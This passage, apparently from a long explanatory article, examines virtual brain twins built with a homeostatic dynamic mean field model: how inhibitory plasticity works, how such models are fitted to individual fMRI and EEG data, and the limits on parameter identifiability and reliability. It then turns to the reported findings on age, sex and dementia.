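For example, suppose the unconnected region that jumped to 9.9 Hz has a target of 3.1 Hz and keeps receiving the extra 0.02 nA. To keep the arithmetic short, inhibition changes in separate steps, with enough time between them for the firing rates to settle. The learning rate multiplied by the step length is 0.008. As before, the figures come from the DMF equations without noise.

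At the start, the inhibitory population fires at 6.0 Hz, so the first change is

$$0.008\times6.0\times(9.9-3.1)\approx0.326$$

This raises the inhibitory strength from 1.008 to 1.334, and excitatory firing drops to 4.4 Hz. The next change is much smaller, because the rate is now only 1.3 Hz above the target.

| | Inhibitory strength | Excitatory firing | Inhibitory firing | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
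| Start | 1.008 | 9.9 Hz | 6.0 Hz | +0.326 |
| After step 1 | 1.334 | 4.4 Hz | 4.4 Hz | +0.046 |
| After step 2 | 1.380 | 4.0 Hz | 4.3 Hz | +0.031 |
| After step 3 | 1.411 | 3.8 Hz | 4.2 Hz | +0.022 |
| After step 4 | 1.433 | 3.6 Hz | 4.1 Hz | +0.017 |

After further steps, the region returns to 3.1 Hz, with an inhibitory strength of about 1.52. If the extra current then stops, this inhibition is too strong and firing falls to 1.3 Hz. The bracket in the formula becomes negative, so the next step lowers the inhibitory strength by about 0.05, and it begins to return towards its original value.

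A higher learning rate can make inhibition overshoot. With a rate of 0.015 instead of 0.008, the first step takes the inhibitory strength to 1.62, past the required 1.52, and firing drops to 2.6 Hz. In the full model, inhibition and firing change together rather than in separate steps, but inhibition can still overshoot when it responds quickly and excitation takes time to fade. The region's firing then swings above and below its target before it settles.

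### Slow waves and mixed states

The twins' HDMF model comes from *The impact of homeostatic inhibitory plasticity in a generative biophysical model* by Mindlin, Coronel-Oliveros, Llabrés, Sitt and Herzog, which appeared in *Network Neuroscience* in 2026. With the new rule, the simulation stays stable under disturbances that destabilized the older version, and it can produce kinds of activity that the older version could not. IFISC reports that the model also "preserves fitting accuracy" for functional connectivity from fMRI, meaning it matches brain scans about as well as before, but gives no correlation or other measure of the match.

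The main new kind of activity is slow waves, in which large groups of neurons alternate between firing and near-silence less than once a second. These waves occur in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. The HDMF model generates similar waves without an outside rhythm to drive them. In the awake state, regions fire irregularly and out of step.

As the researchers vary how fast each region adapts its inhibition, the simulated activity passes from sleep-like slow waves through irregular oscillations to wake-like activity. Overshoot like that in the worked example may partly explain this, since a feedback loop that responds late or too strongly tends to oscillate. IFISC does not describe the mechanism in detail.

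The team also gave different regions different capacities to adapt. Some regions of the simulated brain then showed slow waves while others stayed in the wake-like state. The researchers call these mixed states "chimeric-like" and suggest them as a model for sleepwalking and other parasomnias, in which parts of the brain seem to sleep while others are awake. IFISC mentions no comparison with recordings from sleepwalkers. The result shows that differences in adaptation can produce a mixed state in the model, but not whether they do so in people.

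### The rule in a model of EEG

Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues apply the rule to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG captures changes within milliseconds, so a model has to reproduce fast rhythms that a BOLD signal would blur. They used the Jansen-Rit equations, an older description of the circuits that generate these rhythms. Each region contains two groups of neurons, one tuned to about 10 cycles a second and the other to about 45.

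In this model, too much excitation can push a region's firing rate to its ceiling, where the region stops oscillating and has no rhythm to correlate with those of other regions. When the team ran the model without the rule, correlated activity appeared only in a small range of settings, and hardly at all when the two groups of neurons had roughly equal weight. With the rule set to a time constant of 2 seconds and a target of 2.5 Hz, correlated activity appeared over a much wider range.

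The researchers then compared simulated EEG connectivity with the average from 45 healthy people with a mean age of 71. They scored the match with the structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match. The best version without the rule scored 0.14, and the best version with it scored 0.56.

Not all of that improvement comes from the rule, because the stronger version also had both groups of neurons, while the weaker one had only the 10-cycle group. But without the rule, the model with both groups produced almost no correlations, so in this sense the EEG model needed the rule to fit its data. The HDMF model, by contrast, fits fMRI about as well as the fixed-inhibition version did.

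Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues also simulated sleep, but with a different method. They used simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings from 15 people during both wakefulness and deep sleep. The model best matched the waking data with a target rate of 2.56 Hz, and the deep-sleep data with a target of 2.1 Hz and much weaker coupling between regions. Simulated and real fMRI connectivity correlated moderately, at 0.45 for wakefulness and 0.38 for deep sleep.

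In this model, the speed of adaptation affected only how long inhibition took to settle, not the rhythms. In the HDMF model, it determines whether slow waves appear. The two models therefore produce sleep-like activity for different reasons, even though their rules are closely related and their teams overlap. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues say that the target rate is sufficient to reproduce the difference between sleep and waking, but that other settings could do it too.

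### Tuning first, then simulating

Stasinski and colleagues built a version for The Virtual Brain, a widely used software platform for simulating individual brains. They also used the Jansen-Rit equations, in a network of 84 regions, but split the work into two stages. First they ran the model without noise while the rule tuned each region's inhibition. Then they added noise and ran the simulation from which they calculated brain signals.

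During tuning, the rule responds to a running average of activity over about one second, because the equations produce rapid oscillations and a rule that followed every peak and trough would make inhibition oscillate too. The target is an average level of activity inside the region, not a firing rate. By choosing that level, the researchers can place a region close to the border between two patterns of activity, where noise makes it switch between them. This switching could help explain why functional connectivity in real scans changes over tens of seconds.

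This approach resembles feedback inhibition control in that the computer finds the right inhibition automatically, but the values are again constant during the main simulation. If a researcher changes a region's excitability in this second stage, the model doesn't compensate until the tuning is run again. The HDMF model compensates continuously, which is more lifelike for studying how a brain adapts to a drug over time but less convenient for studying what the drug does before the brain has adapted.

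### Could the rule hide an imbalance caused by disease?

Researchers want to use the twins to detect disturbed excitation-inhibition balance in dementia, but the homeostatic rule counteracts such disturbances and could hide them. In the worked example, a region with 0.02 nA of extra input fires at 3.1 Hz after the rule has acted, the same rate as without the input, so comparing average firing rates would show no difference.

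However, the disturbance leaves inhibitory strength at about 1.52 instead of 1.01. Stronger inhibition can also change how a region responds to further input, so the disturbance may still affect the size of the region's fluctuations and its correlations with other regions, even if its average rate stays the same.

*Local signal variability and functional connectivity* describes a model in which researchers imposed an imbalance between excitation and inhibition directly. To imitate Alzheimer's disease, they made the inhibitory neurons less excitable in all 78 regions, so excitatory firing went up and inhibitory firing went down. By contrast, under a homeostatic rule with an unchanged target, inhibitory synapses would strengthen in response and pull the excitatory rate back down.

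There is some evidence that homeostatic rules make people's simulated activity more alike. *Homeostatic plasticity and emergence of functional networks in a whole-brain model* (2018) tested a different rule, which rescales the excitation arriving at each region. It improved the match with brain data but also reduced the differences between people. This is useful if those differences came from errors in the structural maps, but it loses information if they reflected real differences between brains.

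*Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest* reports that, after damage to the connections between regions, simulated networks recovered their normal patterns when several homeostatic mechanisms worked together, but not when only excitation or only inhibition adapted. This suggests that a model with inhibitory plasticity alone, as IFISC describes the HDMF model, could still show the effects of lost connections.

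Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues propose representing disease by changing the target. A higher target would make the brain overexcitable and a lower one would make it underexcitable, and the rule would maintain the abnormal state instead of correcting it. They suggest that a model could simulate dementia's progression from too much excitability early on to too little later. So far they have changed the target for all regions at once, which they list as a limitation because real regions differ in their receptors and gene activity.

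Whether the stabilizing rule erases differences between the 6,986 twins depends on which settings the team allowed to vary from person to person. Neither IFISC nor 张 says whether everyone had the same target rate. 张 does report that the fitted twins differ by diagnosis in activity level, variability and excitation-inhibition balance, so the rule did not erase every difference. The difference in activity level would be hard to explain if all the twins had reached the same target, because their average excitatory firing would then be the same. The team may have fitted the target to each person, or the regions may have settled at a different rate from the target. How much of the original imbalance survives is unknown. Researchers could test this by simulating scans from a brain with a known imbalance, fitting a twin to them, and checking whether the twin recovers it.

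## How a model is fitted to one person, and how good the fit is

To fit a twin, researchers simulate a scan, compare it with the real one, change the model's parameters and simulate again. They stop when the match no longer improves or the computing time runs out. The result depends on how they clean the scan, which features they compare and how they search for better values. Different parameter values can match the same scan about equally well, so a close match doesn't prove the values are right.

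### The fitting loop

The team has described its own procedure only in outline. The table sets that outline beside the usual practice in the field.

| Step | Usual practice | What the team has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the scan | Correct for head movement, filter out slow drift, discard spoiled images | The analysis took data quality into account |
| Summarise it | Average the signal within each region, then correlate every pair | 90 regions, which make 4,005 pairs |
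| Simulate | Choose starting values, run the equations, convert the result to a BOLD signal | The simulation uses the HDMF model |
| Compare | Calculate one or more measures of fit | The match was "close", with no measure named |
| Change and repeat | Search for values that improve the fit | More than three million simulations in total, with no search method named |

Researchers fit the model to functional connectivity, the correlations in activity between brain regions, rather than matching the simulated and recorded signals moment by moment. These correlations are steadier than the signals themselves. Brain activity at rest rises and falls unpredictably, and the simulation contains random noise, so two runs with identical parameters produce different signals.

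The simulated signal needs a similar form to the real one. Wischnewski, Jarre and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dynamical whole-brain models in high-dimensional parameter spaces*, fitted a simpler model than the twins' to 272 healthy young adults, representing each brain region as a single oscillator. For every trial, they simulated 4,000 seconds of activity and discarded the first 500, because a model needs time to settle from its arbitrary starting point. They then kept one value every 0.72 seconds to match the interval between the scanner's images.

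### What counts as a close match

The most common measure of fit compares two lists, the 4,005 correlations between pairs of regions in the scan and the matching 4,005 from the simulation. Researchers calculate how strongly the two lists correlate. A high value means that the pairs with the strongest links in the scan also tend to have the strongest links in the simulation.

This measure ignores the overall level. Suppose three pairs have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the scan, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the simulation. The two lists correlate perfectly, at 1, although every simulated link is only half as strong as the real one. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) picks up the difference:

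$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{4005}\sum_{i<j}\left(r_{ij}^{\mathrm{sim}}-r_{ij}^{\mathrm{real}}\right)^2}$$

With three pairs instead of 4,005, the example gives an error of 0.22. A perfect match would give 0.

Neither measure accounts for changes in functional connectivity during the scan. To include them, researchers cut the recording into overlapping windows of perhaps a minute, calculate functional connectivity in each, and measure how similar each window is to the others. They call these similarities functional connectivity dynamics. They can then compare the distribution of similarities in the simulation with that in the scan using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

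The fitted parameter values depend on which measure is used to compare the model with the scan. According to *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020), the values that best reproduce ordinary functional connectivity are not the ones that best reproduce its changes over time. Two teams could therefore fit the same model to the same scan and report different values because they compared different features.

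For comparison, another group fitted personal models to 30 patients in *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease*. Simulated and real functional connectivity correlated at 0.45 on average, with an RMSE of 0.18, which the paper describes as high similarity. At that correlation, the models accounted for about a fifth of the variation between region pairs (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

The same paper compared the fit with a baseline, the patient's own structural map. Structural connectivity already resembles functional connectivity to some extent, so a model can score fairly well merely by reproducing that map. For all 30 patients, the fitted model matched the scan better than the map did. A stricter test of a personal model is whether it matches its own subject's scan better than other people's. A model that scored 0.45 on its own subject and 0.44 on everyone else would have captured almost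 nothing specific to that person.

Models can also fit some groups better than others. Wischnewski and colleagues got closer fits for men than for women, and accounting for brain size reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. If models fit patients worse than healthy people, the poorer fit could cause part of any difference in the parameters, so a comparison between groups should report how well the models fit each group.

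### Searching for better values

The simplest method is a grid search. The researcher chooses a set of values for each parameter and simulates every combination. This shows how well the model fits across the whole grid, but the number of simulations rises steeply with each added parameter. With 20 values per parameter, one parameter takes 20 simulations, two take 400 and three take 8,000. *Optimizing Biophysical Large-Scale Brain Circuit Models With Deep Neural Networks* describes this kind of exhaustive search as the most common approach, and notes that most studies therefore tune only one parameter.

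Older versions of the DMF model require each region's inhibition to be set in advance, which adds to the computing time. Herzog and colleagues report that this step took more than two months on 32 processor cores for a standard setup. Their linear formula replaces one unknown per region with a single scaling factor, and the HDMF model doesn't need the step.

Optimisation methods use the results of earlier simulations to choose which parameter settings to simulate next. In Bayesian optimisation, the program tries some random settings and estimates how the fit depends on the parameters. It then simulates a promising setting, updates the estimate and repeats. Herzog and colleagues used this method to fit the DMF model to resting scans in fewer than 350 rounds, which takes minutes on a personal computer. Another popular method, CMA-ES, simulates a batch of settings scattered around a central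 point, moves the centre towards the best of them, and reshapes the scatter for the next batch. Both methods take much less computation than a grid search, but they can settle on a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Three million simulations divided among 6,986 people comes to about 430 each. A grid of that size would allow about 21 values for each of two parameters, or seven or eight for each of three. It couldn't cover a separate parameter for every region, since even two values for each of 90 regions would make more than $10^{27}$ combinations. About 430 simulations per person would also suit Bayesian optimisation, which Herzog knows well, but the public statements don't mention the team using it. The number of fitted parameters can't be inferred from the average either, since Wischnewski and colleagues stopped their Bayesian optimisation after 230 rounds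 even when tuning about 100 parameters at once.

A grid search or an optimiser usually ends with one best setting. Bayesian inference instead estimates how plausible every setting is. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026), a review, includes it among the stages of building a twin. It uses Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid y)\propto p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y$ for the scan data. The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes how plausible each parameter setting was before the scan, based on knowledge such as roughly how fast neurons fire. The likelihood, $p(y\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the data if that setting were correct. Multiplying them gives the posterior, $p(\theta\mid y)$, the plausibility of each setting after the scan.

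Estimating the whole range of plausible parameter values shows how uncertain the best estimate is. Two patients might have the same best estimate of inhibition, 1.2, but the plausible range could be 1.1 to 1.3 for one and 0.6 to 1.8 for the other. Only the first estimate would be much use to a doctor. The drawback is that mapping the whole range usually takes many more simulations than finding one good setting. Bayesian optimisation uses Bayesian reasoning to guide the search, but it normally returns a single best setting rather than a range of parameter values.

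### Different settings, the same scan

A model's parameters are identifiable if the data single out one set of values. Two connected regions are enough to show how this can fail. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts by which their activity differs from its average:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-a\,x_1+c\,x_2+\text{noise},\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-a\,x_2+c\,x_1+\text{noise}$$

The rate $a$ is how quickly a region returns to its average after a disturbance, and $c$ is how strongly each region pushes the other. In the DMF model, stronger local inhibition would increase $a$, and stronger global coupling would increase $c$. If the noise in the two regions is independent and equally strong, the correlation between the regions' activity is $c/a$, so doubling both rates doesn't change it.

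| | Brain 1 | Brain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of return, $a$ | 10 per second | 20 per second |
| Strength of connection, $c$ | 3 per second | 6 per second |
| Correlation of neural activity | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of slow fluctuations, at 0.1 Hz | 0.548 | 0.550 |

The last row matters most for fMRI, because the blood's response filters out fast activity. No scanner could detect a difference of 0.002. Adding more regions doesn't help, because doubling every rate in a model with 90 regions would still leave all 4,005 correlations of neural activity the same. A researcher who fitted only functional connectivity could describe a person as having either weak inhibition and weak coupling or strong inhibition and strong coupling, and both descriptions would fit the data equally well.

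The two brains also differ in how quickly a disturbance shared by both regions fades, which takes about 70 milliseconds in Brain 2 and 140 in Brain 1. EEG could detect this difference, but fMRI is too slow. The slow fluctuations in Brain 2 are also half as large, but stronger noise in Brain 2 would cancel that difference. Rescaling the data would remove it too. BOLD signals have no natural unit, so researchers often rescale every region to the same variance before making comparisons, as Wischnewski and colleagues did.

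They found the same problem in models of real people. They fitted the model to each person 30 times, starting from different random values. When they tuned only two parameters, the fitted coupling was fairly consistent between attempts. They then gave every region its own natural frequency and tuned up to 103 parameters together. The match improved greatly, and its median doubled for one combination of method and brain atlas, but the parameters were no longer consistent between attempts.

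Across 30 attempts to fit the model to one participant, the correlation between simulated and real functional connectivity stayed near 0.59, and the middle half of the results covered a range of about 5% of the median. But the same measure of spread averaged about 90% for the regional frequencies and was 43% for the coupling. For some people, the fitted frequencies fell into two opposite patterns. Regions that were fast in one were slow in the other, yet both reproduced the scan about equally well. Some of the spread may come from the random noise in the simulations.

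Using more parameters therefore improved the fit but made their values less certain. A model with only two parameters may give repeatable values but miss much of what makes a person's scan distinctive. The number of parameters fitted for the twins is one of the most important missing facts.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a model is identifiable. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for identifiability in a different kind of fMRI model, but its analysis assumes observations without error, and some of the conditions concern the design of the experiment. A resting scan contains a lot of error and has no controlled stimulus. Without a proof, researchers can explore the range of settings that fit, but Nowke, Diaz-Pier and colleagues write in *Toward Rigorous Parameterization of Underconstrained Neural Network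 Models* (2018) that this rarely happens. They warn that modellers often explore only a region of settings where the model behaves interestingly, so their conclusions may hold only there.

### Would a second scan give the same twin?

Fitting the same scan repeatedly tests the search. Scanning the same person again tests the whole procedure, including the scanner and the person's state that day. Researchers usually report the result as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

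$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{variance within a person}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each person's value repeats exactly. An ICC near 0 means that two scans of one person differ about as much as scans of two different people. Negative estimates can occur by chance in small samples.

The functional connectivity that the model is fitted to varies between scans of the same person. *The YOUth cohort study* scanned adults twice and found a mean intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.36 for individual connections, with some as high as 0.85 and others below zero. The average connectivity of the whole group was almost identical in the two scans, with a correlation of 0.95. A model fitted very closely to one person's scan will therefore reproduce some features that would not appear in their next scan.

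Longer scans reduce the random error in measured correlations. An eight-minute scan with an image every two seconds has 240 images. If these were independent, random error would shift a correlation near zero by about $1/\sqrt{240}$, or 0.06. Real images are not independent, so the error is larger. Wischnewski and colleagues combined four sessions of 1,200 images for each person, almost an hour of scanning, which few people with dementia could tolerate. Fang and Marxen (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of dynamic functional connectivity parameters for a two-state model*, studied how connectivity changes during a scan. With about 15 minutes of data, their most reliable measure had an ICC of about 0.5, and shorter scans were less reliable.

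Fitted parameters can be less repeatable between scans than the data they are fitted to. *Test-retest reliability of regression dynamic causal modeling* tested a model that estimates the strength and direction of each connection from fMRI. The mean ICC of these strengths was 0.24 at rest, which the paper rates as poor, and 0.42 during a task involving social judgements. This model estimates a strength for every connection, so a twin with only a few parameters might give more repeatable estimates.

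Other results are more encouraging. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* used EEG recordings of people at several levels of sedation and fitted a model to each half of each recording. The connection strengths from the two halves correlated at 0.77 within a person and 0.62 between people, so the models captured something individual. The correlations were lower for connections between excitatory and inhibitory populations, at 0.69 and 0.51. Comparing two halves of a recording is an easier test than comparing separate visits, because the day and the electrode positions are the same. *Dynamic sensitivity analysis*, a review, also concludes that models fitted to ordinary functional connectivity did well on reliability and on telling people apart, especially when they included more personal detail.

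Poor reliability matters less for the average of a large group than for one patient. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the twins could show real differences between groups even if no single twin was dependable. But random error still weakens associations. If the true correlation between a parameter and age were 0.3, and the parameter's ICC were 0.24, the observed correlation would be about $0.3\times\sqrt{0.24}$, or 0.15. With a large sample, researchers can detect such a weak association, but the individual values are no more accurate.

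### What is personal in a twin

*Virtual brain twins* (2024), a review of the field, lists three ways to personalize a model. Researchers can mark out the brain regions on the person's own anatomy, use the person's structural connectivity, and estimate parameters from the person's recordings. *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins*, from the European neuroscience research infrastructure EBRAINS, likewise defines a twin as a model that combines a person's structural and functional data.

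Many studies personalise less than this because diffusion scans are missing or too poor. *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome*, which used Herzog's version of the DMF model, gave each group of participants one consensus structural map, so everyone in a group started from the same connections.

It's unclear whether the twins share a map. In the explanation Vázquez quotes, Ibáñez says the models are personalised from functional MRI and doesn't mention diffusion MRI. That would fit with a shared map, but Ibáñez was speaking to the press and may have left out a detail.

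The meaning of the parameters depends on whether the team used each patient's own connection map or a shared one. Suppose a disease has halved the strength of all of a patient's long-range connections, while the global coupling $G$ is still 2. Signals between regions depend on $G$ multiplied by connection strength, so they are half as strong as in a healthy brain. The patient's own map could account for the lost fibres, and the fitted $G$ could correctly stay at 2. With a shared healthy map, the fit would have to lower $G$ to 1. In practice the damage would be uneven, and a model with a shared map might compensate by changing the inhibition in particular regions instead, so a loss of fibres could look like a disturbance of the excitation-inhibition balance.

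### Head motion and different scanners

Head movements of less than a millimetre can disturb the BOLD signal across the whole brain. They tend to raise the measured correlation between neighbouring regions and lower it between distant ones. Older people and people with dementia often find it harder to lie still, so this error could produce a false difference between groups. A larger sample would only make that difference look more certain. The model has no term for head motion, so fitting it to such a scan would change the parameters that describe the brain to reproduce the distorted correlations.

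Researchers therefore realign the images, remove the part of the signal that varies with the recorded movement, and often discard the worst images or whole scans. Stricter rules for discarding data remove more of the distortion but can exclude the most severely ill patients.

Differences in scanning also affect the measurements. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Synchrony and Metastability in Resting State fMRI*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that two measures of how brain regions move in and out of step were fairly reliable, but that this depended strongly on the strength of the scanner's magnet, the spatial resolution and the time between scans. Removing noise improved reliability. In a study of 16 countries, all of these probably varied from site to site.

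Vázquez reports that the twin study's main results remained consistent after the team accounted for age, sex, diagnosis, country, scanner and data quality, so a simple difference between scanners is less likely to explain them. How much this adjustment helps depends on how the groups were spread across sites. If one hospital scanned most of the patients with a particular disease and another scanned most of the healthy people, no calculation could cleanly separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. Adjusting for the scanner would remove part of the real difference between the groups, and not adjusting would leave in the scanner's effect. The problem is smaller if most sites scanned both patients and healthy people. Adjusting for data quality also corrects for movement only as far as the quality score measures the damage it does.

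### The comparison with grey matter

The team also checked the twins against anatomical scans, which record the brain's structure rather than its activity. They found that modelled regional excitability correlates with the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. Grey matter volume declines with age, and declines faster in dementia.

The correlation is evidence that the modelled excitability isn't just noise from the fitting. If the search had returned more or less arbitrary values, as it did for the regional frequencies in the 103-parameter models, those values should have had little relation to the amount of tissue. It also makes biological sense that a region that has lost neurons and synapses would respond differently to its inputs.

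But the two measures could be correlated even if the model's mechanism were wrong. When a region shrinks, fluid takes up more of the space that the scanner averages over, which weakens the BOLD signal even if the surviving neurons behave as before. The weaker signal might then change the fitted value for excitability. Age and disease also affect blood vessels, head motion and grey matter, so either could link the two measures indirectly.

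If the team compared regions rather than people, the structural map itself could also produce some relation between volume and excitability. Larger regions tend to have more fibres in the map, partly because they have more surface for fibres to reach, and the model gives well-connected regions stronger inhibition.

The check also doesn't solve the problem of identifiability. In the example with two regions, suppose people with less grey matter also had a lower $c/a$. A researcher who held $c$ fixed would find that grey matter was correlated with the rate of return, $a$, and might conclude that inhibition had changed. Another who held $a$ fixed would find that it was correlated with the strength of the connection, $c$. The outside measurement would support both researchers, but at most one would be right about the cause.

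Stronger support would come from measuring excitation and inhibition more directly. Researchers could use magnetic resonance spectroscopy to estimate GABA levels in a part of the brain, or give volunteers a drug that strengthens inhibition and see whether the fitted inhibition rises. Neither method is perfect (the total amount of GABA, for example, isn't the same as the strength of inhibitory signals), but both could show that the model is wrong in a way that grey matter volume can't. Following the same people over time would test whether the twins can predict change.

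### What others can check with the shared material

Sharing code makes it easier to find errors and to see choices that a short description omits, such as the measure of fit and the range of parameter values searched. Herzog and colleagues had already released their fast version of the DMF model, which runs from MATLAB and Python. The fitted parameters are less informative than the code, because a single value for each person doesn't show how much that value could change before the fit got noticeably worse.

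Medical scans are harder to share because they can identify people. *Diversity-sensitive brain clocks linked to biophysical mechanisms in aging and dementia* (2025), an earlier study, published its tables of functional and structural connectivity but offered the raw recordings only on request. Such tables are enough to repeat a fit to functional connectivity, but checking the correction for head motion requires the scans themselves.

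Vazquez reports that the team has released the simulations as well as the final values. If so, other researchers could, without running the model again, check whether a scan determines a person's inhibition. For each person, they could select from the roughly 430 settings the team tried those that fitted almost as well as the best one. If these settings all had similar inhibition, the estimate would look well supported, at least within the range the team searched. If their inhibition ranged from weak to strong, the scan would not have determined that person's inhibition, even if the twin matched the scan closely.

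## What the twins show about age, sex and dementia

How regular the simulated activity was over time was more closely related to age than any other property the team examined in the 6,986 twins. Women's twins also differed from men's. People with different diagnoses differed in their combination of activity level, variability and excitation-inhibition balance, and those with frontotemporal degeneration were furthest from the healthy pattern.

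Earlier models of aging and dementia may help explain these differences, but they differ on whether dementia leaves the brain with too much excitation or too little.

### Age and the regularity of brain activity

Regularity is separate from both the average level of activity and how much it varies. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 4, 2, 1, 4, 2, 3 contain the same eight numbers, so their average and spread are the same. In the first, consecutive numbers differ by at most 1, so you can guess the next number fairly well from the current one. In the second, they differ by 2 on average, so your guess would be much worse.

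The regularity of a simulated brain region's activity depends largely on how long a disturbance lasts. If activity returns to its average at a rate of 10 per second, 37% of a random fluctuation remains after a tenth of a second. At 20 per second, 14% remains. Stronger inhibition speeds up the return and makes activity less predictable. Stronger coupling tends to do the opposite, because neighbouring regions send part of each fluctuation back. Several biological changes could therefore produce the link with age, and measuring regularity alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

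Older blood vessels could also produce such a link. If they respond more sluggishly, the BOLD signal becomes smoother, and a model that uses the same blood-flow constants for everyone might reproduce this by making neural activity more regular. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Brain Network Connectivity Maintains Cognition across the Lifespan* accounted for this by fitting both the blood's response and the interactions between neurons to resting scans of 602 healthy adults aged 18 to 88. Age still affected the connections within and between three large brain networks. Cognitive performance also depended more strongly on neural dynamics in older people, which the study attributes partly to less stable neural activity. So it's plausible that the twins reflect a real change in neural activity, although that study used a different model and didn't measure regularity in the same way.

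A link with age across a sample also doesn't necessarily reflect change within a person. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old were born 50 years apart, and they may differ in schooling, childhood illness and smoking as well as in age. The oldest volunteers, who must be able to travel to a hospital and lie still in a scanner, are probably healthier than most people their age, so a volunteer sample may understate the effects of aging.

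### Women and men

Earlier studies of brain age gaps also found differences by sex. According to *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia* (2024), women in Latin America and the Caribbean had larger gaps than men, among both healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease. Signal quality, demographics and scanning methods didn't explain the results. *Diversity-sensitive brain clocks linked to biophysical mechanisms in aging and dementia*, which used EEG, also found larger gaps in women, and especially large ones in women with Alzheimer's.

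Sex can be hard to separate from diagnosis. Coronel-Oliveros, Gónzalez Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Viscous dynamics associated with hypoexcitation and structural disintegration in neurodegeneration*, studied EEG recordings from 332 people in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Turkey. Men made up 35 of the 44 patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia, but only 53 of the 147 healthy participants. If some parameter were 1 unit higher in men than in women, and the disease had no effect on it, the patients' average would still be 0.43 units higher than the healthy group's.

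The twin team adjusted for sex, which removes an average difference of this kind. The usual adjustment doesn't remove a sex difference that changes with age or diagnosis, such as one that appears only after menopause, unless researchers also model that change. Models can also fit one sex better than the other, as Wischnewski and colleagues found in healthy young adults.

### Far from healthy, in no single direction

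The reported difference between diagnoses is in three measures combined. A group can differ greatly from healthy people on the combination even if it isn't consistently higher or lower on any single measure.

To see how, put each measure on a scale where the healthy average is 0 and one unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, among healthy people. A patient's distance from the healthy average is then

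$$d=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2}$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the patient's scores for activity level, variability and excitation-inhibition balance. Here are four invented patients:

| | Activity level | Variability | Excitation-inhibition balance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| Patient 2 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Patient 3 | +1 | +2 | −2 | 3 |
| Patient 4 | −1 | −2 | +2 | 3 |
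| Group average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The group's average on each measure is exactly normal, so a comparison of averages would find no difference. Yet every patient is 3 units from the healthy average. If the three measures are independent and follow bell curves, healthy people are 1.6 units away on average, and only about 3% are at least 3 units away.

A person can also be unusual in how their scores combine on measures that normally go together. Suppose activity level and variability have a correlation of 0.9 in healthy people. A score of +1 or −1 on either measure is unremarkable by itself, and so is +1 on both. But fewer than one healthy person in 20,000 would have a combination as unusual as +1 on one and −1 on the other. Researchers detect such cases with a version of the distance formula that accounts for the correlations.

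Recordings of real patients also show both increases and decreases in connectivity between brain regions. *Divergence of cortical neurophysiology across different neurodegenerative disorders compared to healthy ageing* compared brain rhythms in people with Alzheimer's and healthy people. Connectivity was higher in the patients for the slowest rhythm, delta, and for the fast gamma rhythm, but lower for alpha and beta, which lie between them.

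However, noisy scans can also produce a large distance, even without disease. Distance is never negative, so errors in opposite directions add to it instead of cancelling out. If patients had healthy brains but their scans were noisier, so that each score had a spread of 1.5 instead of 1, their average distance would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Head movement could add this kind of noise.

"Furthest from healthy" could also mean either the largest average distance or the largest distance for the average patient. In the table, the average of the four distances is 3, but the distance of the average patient is 0. Patients with frontotemporal degeneration could well be scattered in different directions, because the disease has both behavioural and language forms. It's also the rarest of the three diagnoses in the study, so if the team compared group averages, this group would tend to look further away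 by chance. With three measures, the average of 25 people would typically be off by about 0.35 units ($\sqrt{3/25}$), and the average of 400 people by less than 0.09.

However, an earlier study found the same ranking. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues measured how the correlations between brain regions changed from one 8-second window to the next. They called the activity "viscous", meaning poorly coordinated, when many of the correlations moved in opposite directions. For the beta rhythm, viscosity was 0.80 standard deviations higher in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people, and 1.29 higher in patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia. In a second group, recorded with different equipment, the figures were 0.55 and 1.36. The researchers measured viscosity directly from the EEG, without a brain model, which makes it more likely that the twins' ranking reflects the disease.

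### What earlier models inferred

Too much or too little excitation would disrupt communication in the brain. *Inferring excitation-inhibition dynamics using a maximum entropy model* explains that a signal that activates too many neurons spreads widely and goes astray, while one that activates too few fades before delivering its information. Four studies used whole-brain models to infer which of these happens in aging or dementia.

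In *Biophysical models applied to dementia patients* (2024), Moguilner, Herzog and colleagues fitted the DMF model to resting fMRI scans of 414 people who had Alzheimer's disease, had behavioural frontotemporal dementia or were healthy. The patients' models had weaker local inhibition in the regions where brain tissue was degenerating, and the loss was greater in people who had been ill for longer. This study is the closest predecessor of the twin study, since Herzog worked on both and both use fMRI and related equations.

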